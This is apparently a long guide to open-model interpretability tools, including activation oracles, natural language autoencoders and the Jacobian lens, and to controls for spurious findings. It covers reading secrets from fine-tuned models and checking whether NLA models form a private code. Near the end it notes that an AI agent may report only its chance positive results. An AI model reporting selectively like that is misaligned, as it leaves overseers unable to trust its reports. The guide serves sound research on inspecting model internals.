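Even with attention included, a graph covers one prompt and usually one predicted token. The model may compute its answer differently when the question is reworded, so a general claim about how it finds capitals requires many graphs, which are slow to compare. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

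Error terms are another problem because, if the strongest route to the answer passes through them, the graph shows where the computation happens but not how it works. Graphs also leave out inactive features, so they are poor at showing why something didn't happen, such as why a safety feature didn't activate on a harmful request. And since transcoders learn features in much the same way as SAEs, their features can also split or absorb one another.

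A good first project uses a prompt on which the error terms are small and the answer depends on an identifiable intermediate step. It also helps to decide which intervention would count against the explanation before seeing its result.

### Asking an activation oracle

Reading a graph takes a lot of human judgement. An activation oracle is a language model trained to do some of this work by answering questions about activations from another model or a copy of itself. The paper *Activation Oracles* builds on LatentQA, an earlier method that had been tried mainly on narrow tasks.

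The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then some placeholder tokens, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, a hook adds one activation from the target model to each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the activation being studied. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without separate tuning.

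The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a hidden instruction, such as one telling the target model to talk like a pirate.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets.
- Requests to predict the words just before or after the activation.

Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on an H100, which costs about $34 at the median rental price given earlier. Training the one for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on the newer H200. The trained oracles are free to download.

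The main tests used models that had learned a secret. In one, a copy of Gemma 2 9B played the word game Taboo, giving hints about a word it had been trained never to say. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also outperformed earlier interpretability methods on the other two kinds of secret, but on one of them the margin was only 59% to 52%, and a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

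The oracles had trained on activations from the original models, never from the copies with secrets, so people who fine-tune models can use one oracle for many variants. When given the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, oracles could also often identify the kind of bad advice the fine-tuned model had been trained on.

An oracle can also report its own inferences as if they were the model's. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. The oracle might infer this from those facts and report it anyway. A linear probe is much less likely to do this because it can only take a weighted sum of the activations.

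### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike an oracle, which answers only the question it is given, an NLA turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text without a question. It is trained with a reward for text from which another model can rebuild the activation.

The first model is the activation verbalizer (AV), a copy of the target model that takes an activation in place of one token and writes a description. The second is the activation reconstructor (AR), which contains only the early and middle layers of the target model and turns the description back into an activation. If h is the original activation and z is the description, the training loss is:

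L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. An FVE of 0.75 means the squared error is a quarter of what guessing h̄ would give.

Training from scratch fails because the AV has never seen an activation as input and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. These lists are in practice summaries of the text, and the AV learned to write them from the activations while the AR learned to produce the activations from them. This usually gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

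Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. For the open models, each step works like this:

1. The AV writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The AR rebuilds an activation from each one.
3. Training makes the AV more likely to write the descriptions that gave the better reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier writing.
4. The AR trains on the same descriptions, to rebuild the activations more accurately.

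The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated finished with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

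They also tested whether a description was connected to what the model did next. They took a description of Claude planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and ran both versions through the AR. They then used the difference between the two rebuilt activations as a steering direction. Adding it changed the rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

### Which open models have NLAs, and what training one takes

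Anthropic released NLAs for four open models, and kitft's *NLA Models* lists them on Hugging Face with their layers. Others have since trained more. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* documents the largest of these, and AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* describes a much smaller one. Neuronpedia hosts another, which Andy Xu trained for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that Caleb DeLeeuw trained early versions for Gemma 4 E2B on a consumer card with 4 GB of memory.

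| Model | Layer | Trained by | Final FVE, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | Anthropic | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | Anthropic | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | Anthropic | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | Anthropic | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 | ceselder | about 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | | AlexWortega | |
| Qwen, 1.5B | | Andy Xu | |
| Gemma 4 E2B | | Caleb DeLeeuw (unfinished) | |

The FVE for Qwen2.5-7B was measured on the training data and comes from the model's download page, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*. These numbers don't show which NLA is best because, as ceselder points out, FVE depends on how much each model's activations vary, so it is only comparable between NLAs for the same model and layer.

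A large NLA is expensive to train. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. At the median price, that costs about $1,950, excluding the warm start and any failed runs. For Qwen3.6-27B, ceselder used six of Nvidia's newer B200 cards at about 440 seconds a step, so the full 800 steps would take about four days. But the first 100 steps, about 12 hours, raised the FVE from 0.53 to 0.73, nearly four-fifths of the total gain, so someone on a small budget could stop there.

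Using an NLA is also slow, because the AV writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Neuronpedia runs the Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B versions for free and allows each user 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens in each. Each user can therefore get up to 1,920 descriptions an hour, which is plenty for a small study of carefully chosen tokens.

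The smallest NLAs may be too weak for subtle questions. Neuronpedia found Xu's version surprisingly good with simple concepts but couldn't get it to show planning in poetry.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words instead of a description, and it needs no second language model. It builds on the logit lens, an older method that decodes an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer, to show which words it makes most likely. The logit lens often gives nonsense in earlier layers because the model represents information differently there.

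Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ)

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token, and norm is the usual rescaling. For Gemma 2 2B, J_ℓ is a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix, or about 5.3 million numbers per layer. Averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model say, regardless of how the model uses it in a particular prompt.

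On the spider question, the lens ranks "spiders" first for the Qwen model, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Users can also swap two words' directions to see whether the answer changes. Neuronpedia warns that this intervention can easily be too strong for small models, and that limiting the swap to fewer layers helps.

The lens only covers concepts that are single tokens, so it can miss a name or idea that takes several. Gurnee and colleagues found its output mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. In the last few layers, it mainly shows the word the model is about to output.

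The lens takes little compute. By July 2026, Neuronpedia had ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. *JLence*, an independent reproduction, fitted lenses for models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on one Apple laptop chip. The lens is also a useful check on an NLA because it ranks words and can't produce a made-up explanation. If an NLA's output describes the model as thinking about spiders, but no related word ranks highly in any middle layer, the claim needs other support.

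### Invented details and paraphrased text

NLA descriptions regularly include quotations, names and details that aren't in the text the model read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might name a source that isn't in the passage.

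Anyone can check such a claim against the text. A claim that the model suspects a trick comes from the same process but is harder to check. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest giving them more weight. Deleting true claims from a description also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

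Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the training goal. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true, just as a shelf number can identify a library book without describing its contents. This seems right, so a high FVE is weak evidence that any particular sentence in the description is true.

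There is also evidence that NLAs mostly describe the input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that one model's AR can use descriptions written by another model's AV. The switch reduces performance by the equivalent of roughly 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If a description works for two models, it is probably more about the text they both read than about what either model did with that text.

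Activation oracles have a similar weakness, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls text inversion. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting words near an activation, so it can recover the nearby text and answer from that, as any language model could, without reading anything else from the activation. An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When asked what a Chinese model was hiding about a censored topic, the oracle relied mainly on facts from its own pretraining.

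The paper tested the public Qwen3 oracles on three tasks that text inversion couldn't solve:

- Predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem.
- Telling whether a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer, when the model's written reasoning never mentioned the user.
- Working out what confused the model about a logic puzzle with key information missing.

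The oracles did barely better than chance, or no better, on all three. Elsewhere, their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when asked for specifics, they gave confident but made-up details. They did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting slight steering before it affected the model's text.

Part of this result may come from the scoring. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On their own test of whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But when they compared how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" on different examples, its AUROC was 0.83, so it did detect a difference that its yes-or-no answers didn't show. The scoring doesn't explain the repeated numbers in the arithmetic task.

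The Taboo tests are better evidence that these tools can read more than the text, because the secret word isn't in the prompt and a paraphrase of the prompt can't reveal it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's. The NLAs recovered the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models the NLAs hadn't seen. But fine-tuning put the secret words into these models, and a thought that arises naturally in an ordinary model may be much weaker in the activations.

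A simple control for both kinds of tool is to give an ordinary language model the same text and question, without the activations. If that model does equally well, the activation reader has added nothing.

### How much the repairs have helped

Bauer and colleagues attributed some of the vagueness to the oracles' training questions, many of which were about details of a complicated prompt that the activations might not contain. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second that were hard to answer from the text of the first. They also trained on the target model's own writing, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the injected activations.

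These changes raised the score on their new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, more than any other single change. The score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205 but stayed low. Oracles trained on the new questions at first made more things up, probably because they made more specific claims, but the later changes more than reversed this. Bauer and colleagues describe the improved oracles as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use. Oracles given extra training on a set of difficult reasoning tasks still did no better than simple linear probes.

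Two of their suggestions require no training. One is to give the oracle more context. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The other is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On Taboo, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. This suits someone who needs a few reliable leads and can accept missing the rest.

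In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried similar repairs on an NLA for Qwen3-8B. Their AV received activations from 28 layers and a weighted mix of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 steps of training, Claude also rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised false ones. The changes improved most of their measures, including the accuracy of claims about the text, though rewarding accuracy made the NLA less sensitive to steering.

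The timing of that reward mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, mainly because its descriptions became vaguer. Its description of a notice about a Korean language programme became "academic event or presentation announcement", which is unlikely to be wrong but not very useful.

They also tested whether NLAs could reveal information in Qwen3-8B's activations that the model didn't report well. They had Qwen predict facts about a text's author, such as their native language, either from the text itself or from NLA descriptions of its own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so having a stronger model read the text may be a simpler way to get the same information.

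Neither the new design nor longer training made the NLA better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations carry little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-reading tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Removing the hint and running the model again is a more reliable way to check whether the hint caused the error, and it takes less compute.

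Longer training can make an NLA worse. Every measure improved in the first 100 steps. Later, the reconstructions kept improving, but the scores for revealing how Qwen solved a maths problem and for dating a piece of prose fell. Anyone training an NLA should save several checkpoints and test them on examples with known answers that resemble the real task, because the checkpoint with the highest FVE may not be the most useful. For Qwen3.6-27B, ceselder guesses that the best checkpoint is step 300.

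## Checking that a finding is real, including work done by AI agents

With free tools, one person can go from a question to a convincing chart in an afternoon, but the chart may be wrong. In a laboratory, a colleague would probably ask about the controls before the result went any further. Someone working alone has to check the controls themselves, and they usually hope the result is true.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper repeats the exercise with an untrained, randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model. On 300 sentences from film reviews,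 some of its activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations were probably flukes, but the probe's success may not have been, because the activations of a random network still carry information about the words in a sentence.

### Six checks, cheapest first

Suppose someone has found a direction in an 8-billion-parameter model that seems to represent flattering the user. The figures in this example are invented.

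Researchers should start with a simple baseline, which can show that the new method adds nothing. If a direction in the model's activations identifies flattering answers 88% of the time, and a language model that only reads the answers does so 91% of the time, the direction may be real but isn't useful as a detector. A linear probe on the raw activations is another baseline to try. Repeating the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights also helps. If the score there is 84%, most of the 88% comes from the words in the text. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied a test of this kind to probes, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

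A random-direction control catches effects that any large disturbance would cause. If steering with the flattery direction cuts flattery by 30 points and steering with a random vector of the same length cuts it by 25, most of the effect may not be specific to flattery. Random vectors are fairly easy to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they mostly miss the directions the model uses. A harder test is to compare against the difference between the average activations on two unrelated groups of prompts. Using more controls also makes a chance result less likely. A useless direction has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 similar ones, and a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99.

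Testing on held-out prompts, which weren't used to find the direction, reveals overfitting and lucky picks. If someone compares 16,384 SAE features between two groups of prompts and accepts any difference significant at the 5% level, about 819 features will pass by chance. The best of them will look impressive on the original prompts but much weaker on new ones. The new prompts need different sentence structures as well as different names, or they will share the quirks of the old ones.

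A causal test detects information that the model contains but doesn't use. For example, a probe might be 95% accurate, yet removing the direction it found leaves the model's answers unchanged. Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because backup attention heads may have compensated for the removal.

Running the experiment on a second model helps show whether a finding is specific to the first. If the effect is 30 points in Llama 3.1 8B but 2 in Qwen3-8B, the Llama result may still be correct, but the claim should be about Llama rather than language models in general.

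Releasing the code lets other people catch mistakes the author missed, such as a hook on the wrong layer. If someone else runs the code and gets a different number, that is a sign of trouble. The release should include the prompts, random seeds and library versions. It should also include a record of failed runs, because someone who sees only the successful experiment can't tell how many others came before it.

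### A patch that opens an unused route

A finding can pass a causal test for the wrong reason. Researchers who think of concepts as directions often patch only one direction within an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are activations from two prompts, patching from a into b along v gives:

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong using a network small enough to check by hand. It has three hidden units and copies its input to its output:

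hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

All the information travels through h₃. The first unit, h₁, changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, could change the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose the network runs on 1, and we patch in the activation for 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ gives the same output. The first patch added part of the difference in h₁ to h₂, which created a route that the network never uses.

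Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which relies on gradient descent, to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. They searched the MLP in layer 8, although the original study of the circuit had found no significant contribution from it. That MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions can't affect its output. They then ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8.

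| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: that direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: the whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: the direction DAS found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: that direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: the whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

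A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average, and a negative value means it became more confident in the right one. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the three name movers can't read. Removing the disconnected part leaves most of the residual-stream direction's effect but eliminates most of the MLP direction's.

Held-out prompts would not have caught this problem, because these results already come from new names, objects and sentence templates. A random-weight control might have caught it, since Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect, after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones.

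The trap also affects work on where models store facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patches of this kind could change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Earlier work found that editing a fact works even in layers that don't seem to store it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. The patching results may explain that finding.

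Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagree with this account. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) apply the same test to h₃, which everyone agrees is the right direction in the toy network. After they remove its disconnected part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer. They also think a flip rate of 4.2% means the method found nothing, since their own studies often reach rates such as 85%. Makelov et al. had defended their measure by arguing that one component can matter without flipping the answer alone.

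Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part doesn't settle the question. The whole-MLP result is stronger evidence, because it shows that the layer's normal variation between prompts doesn't push GPT-2 towards the other name. The layer might still carry the information in two directions that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. It's sensible to patch the whole component as well, and to distrust any direction that has a much larger effect than the component containing it. The residual stream at the last token is a safer place to search, because everything computed earlier at that token passes through it.

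### Circuit scores that change with the test

The Mary and John circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when researchers disabled everything outside it, a step called ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the figure depends heavily on the details. Two of the three worked independently, so this is also an example of what people outside institutions can contribute. They list six choices:

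- The size of the parts, such as whole attention heads or single neurons.
- Whether to replace a part's output everywhere or only along particular connections.
- What to replace it with, such as zeros, an average or an activation from another prompt.
- Whether to do this at every token or only at some.
- Whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one.
- Whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

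No two of the seven earlier studies that they compared made the same six choices.

The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular tokens. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections, which fits the published description of the circuit better, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit exaggerates the model's preference. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages generally lowered the score, as did making the replacements at every token.

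The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On the real circuit, some prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a reasonable average and still fail on many sentences.

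To find out which method gives the right circuit, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms. One outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". It needs a connection that carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every text of a given length. The connection seems unnecessary if its activation is swapped for one from another text, because this preserves the position information, but it seems essential if the activation is replaced with zeros, which removes that information. Three automatic methods had previously failed to recover the "true" circuit perfectly because the researchers had defined it using zeros, while the methods used other texts. Once the definitions matched, all three recovered it perfectly.

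Both definitions are valid, but they measure different things. On the Mary and John task, using zeros tests both how the model decides to output a name and how it chooses which one, while using averages tests only the choice. A score means little unless the researcher reports the method, and two scores are comparable only if the method was the same.

Reporting several scores takes little extra work. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that can load a model, find a circuit and run six diagnostics on it in four lines of code. The library uses several diagnostics because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

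### Whether the better score belongs to the better circuit

Even with the method fixed, the circuit with the higher score may not be the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four tasks with published circuits and on ten small models with known mechanisms from the InterpBench benchmark. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They gave each circuit a standard score based on how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model (or, for one task, a valid answer) on 100 other prompts. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the second measure.

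The circuits came from four automatic methods. EAP estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and EAP-IG averages those gradients over several steps. ACDC tests and removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. The table gives results for tests that replaced activations with ones from other prompts.

| Method | Misranked pairs, published circuits | Misranked pairs, known mechanisms | Lowest average agreement on a known mechanism |
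|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% | 25.8% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% | 96.6% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 16.2% | 93.9% |

The last column is encouraging for every method except EAP, although a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without using the same connections. Most misrankings here were also small, with an average loss of 2 percentage points or less. The results with zeros were much worse. On one known mechanism, the score ranked an altered circuit above the real one in 71.7% of comparisons, and in those cases the altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

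Geng and colleagues blame the replaced activations, which expose the circuit to inputs it would never receive in the intact model. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. This corrected 96 of the rankings, and the corrections held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the experiment shows that the replacements contribute to the problem but doesn't offer a routine fix. The design is also somewhat circular, because the measure of agreement itself comes from ablated runs.

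*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that incompatible explanations can fit equally well, because a large network often has several routes that could each produce the same behaviour. Better scores and random-weight controls wouldn't solve this. More varied interventions may help, because two explanations that agree on one kind of patch may predict different results for another. A researcher who has only one explanation should at least try to think of a rival and an experiment that would distinguish the two.

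### Features that change with the wording

The same doubt applies to features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences and checked whether the same SAE and transcoder features stayed active in five families of open models. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after:

overlap = features in both lists / features in either list

If two lists of 20 features share 14, they contain 26 distinct features, so the overlap is 14/26, or 0.54. For Gemma 2 2B's SAEs, the average overlap across layers was 0.78 when a single word was replaced with a synonym and 0.54 when a language model rephrased the sentence. For GPT-2's SAEs, the averages were 0.37 and 0.13, respectively. An overlap of 0.13 means the two lists share only four or five of their 20 features.

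These figures cover only the rewordings Ladner and Althoff tried, and others could be worse, so they also looked for guarantees. They enclosed the activations that a set of rewordings produces, along with everything between them, and used verification software to bound the largest error an SAE or transcoder could make in that region. In GPT-2, these bounds grew in later layers. Loose bounds can't explain this, because the largest errors they found by direct search grew too. Training one SAE using these bounds cut its proven maximum error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording.

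The title overstates the results. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym changes, and features should change when the model's computation does. Replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can also change a sentence's meaning, and the enclosed region contains activations that no real text would produce. Still, the results are a good reason not to approve or refuse a request by reading a few top features. Anyone whose finding depends on one feature can write ten paraphrases of each prompt and see how often the feature stays active.

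### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of this work. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that starting interpretability research was often a matter of "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". One of their examples is MechInterp-Replication, a harness (a fixed structure of instructions and checks for a coding agent) that Zach Goldfine built while learning interpretability from the ARENA course. The user asks Claude Code or Codex to replicate a specific paper on a specific model, and the agent runs the experiments and submits the results to a shared collection. Small models can run on a MacBook.

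Goldfine used the harness for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, across six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Doing this by hand would take a lot of tedious work, so agents could make checking findings on a second model routine. But nobody had yet compared the harness's replications with people's, which Neuronpedia listed as something it hoped to see. If an agent fails to replicate a paper, someone has to find out whether the paper is wrong or the agent made a mistake.

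David Chanin had Claude try to improve SAEs by itself, using SynthSAEBench as the test. This task suits an agent because the benchmark's features are known, which makes a real improvement easy to measure. An agent told only to improve reconstruction could make the SAE's features worse.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a much larger share of the research. The system has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, verifying results and revising the work. It uses a database of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 methods. The verification agent checks whether reported numbers come from completed runs and whether a conclusion still holds with a different method, dataset or model. In a test on 16 published papers, human experts and Claude Opus 5 judged the system's replications more reliable than those produced by Claude Code alone or an earlier AI-scientist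 system.

In one case study, Mechanist investigated how Pythia-1B separates facts from other people's beliefs. For example, a prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Setting one attention head to zero cut the model's accuracy about what James believes from 0.86 to 0.34, but its accuracy about the real location stayed at 0.71. Setting three other heads to zero cut accuracy about the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy about James's belief to 1.00. Mechanist concluded that the model has separate heads for the two tasks.

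The experiment is well designed because it shows that each intervention harms one ability much more than the other. But a simpler explanation also fits the second result. Without those three heads, the model may repeat whichever city the prompt mentioned, which would be right for every question about James and wrong for most questions about reality. Prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone would help distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the test with averages instead of zeros would also be worthwhile.

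An agent may not notice that kind of alternative by itself. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents also seem unlikely to borrow methods from other fields. Their example of such borrowing is a tool Michael Kenney built to analyse attribution graphs with a technique from systems biology. Mechanist might help, since it can also search 43 million papers from 26 fields, but its users still have to set the goals and decide what counts as success.

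Someone working alone may be tempted to use the same model as both researcher and reviewer. Mechanist avoids this by having GPT-5.4 review work by Claude Opus 4.7. Before the agent starts, the human researcher should choose the controls and decide what result would count against the hypothesis. They should also recalculate the main number themselves. They can test the agent by giving it a model with random weights without telling it. If it reports a circuit in that model, the other circuits it reports deserve less trust.

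Agents also worsen the problem of lucky results. An agent that tests 200 false hypotheses overnight at the 5% level will get about ten positive results. It may report only those in its summary, so readers need the full log to judge them.

### Publishing without an institution

Since October 2026, arXiv, where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, has limited each author to two new submissions a month, with at most three active at once. This should rarely affect someone who carries out all the checks above, because few people can do two such studies in a month. But someone who uses agents to produce a dozen small replications would do better to combine them into one paper, or to put them in a public code repository and list them on Neuronpedia's Interpretability Explorer, which accepts replications from anyone.

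For a newcomer, arXiv's older endorsement system is probably a bigger obstacle than the cap. First-time submitters to a field generally need an established author to vouch for them, and someone outside a university may not know one. arXiv separately restricts literature reviews and position papers in computer science, but The Decoder reports that this doesn't affect ordinary research papers.

According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would penalise every listed author of a paper with clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references. A solo author has no co-author to catch such errors, so it is worth opening every reference before submitting.

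### Questions for a funder

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. A funder can ask about both without following the mathematics:

- What result would have made the researcher give up the claim, and did they write it down before running the experiment?
- How well does a prompt or a linear probe do on the same data?
- How many features, layers and hypotheses did the researcher or their agent try before finding this one?
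- Does the effect survive new wording and a second model?
- If the claim depends on patching one direction, what happens when they patch the whole component?
- If it depends on a circuit score, how much does the score change with another ablation method?
- Which parts did an AI agent do, and what did a person check?
- Has anyone else run the code and got the same number?

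## What individuals have produced, and who maintains their tools

Several well-known interpretability results came from one person or a few people working outside a laboratory. These results are the main evidence that open releases have made solo research possible. But one of the most famous didn't involve an open model, and most of the people involved had mentors, grants or both. Their tools also depend on a few individuals to maintain them, sometimes with only a couple of months of funding at a time.

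### Two discoveries in very small models

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which Neel Nanda wrote in 2022 after leaving Anthropic, explains how a tiny transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. Nanda trained the model on 30% of all possible sums. It memorised them but failed on the rest until much later in training, when it suddenly began to get those right too. Researchers call this grokking, and it was a well-known puzzle at the time.

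Nanda found that the trained model adds numbers using waves. It turns each input x into cos(wx) and sin(wx), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and does the same for y. It then multiplies these values and combines the results:

cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx) cos(wy) − sin(wx) sin(wy)

A similar identity gives sin(w(x + y)). From these, the model computes a score for each possible answer z:

score(z) = sum over w of A_w × cos(w(x + y − z))

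Here A_w is the weight of each wave. For the right answer, x + y − z is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. A single wave would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, for example, the cosine is 0.998 for an answer that is off by 8. The model combined five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

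This formula explains 95% of the variance in the model's logits. Once Nanda knew the algorithm, he could look for its parts in earlier checkpoints, and he found that they grew steadily during the long period when the model still failed on new sums. Barez and colleagues still treat grokking as the most complete demonstration that measurements inside a model can track a new ability before it shows in the model's behaviour.

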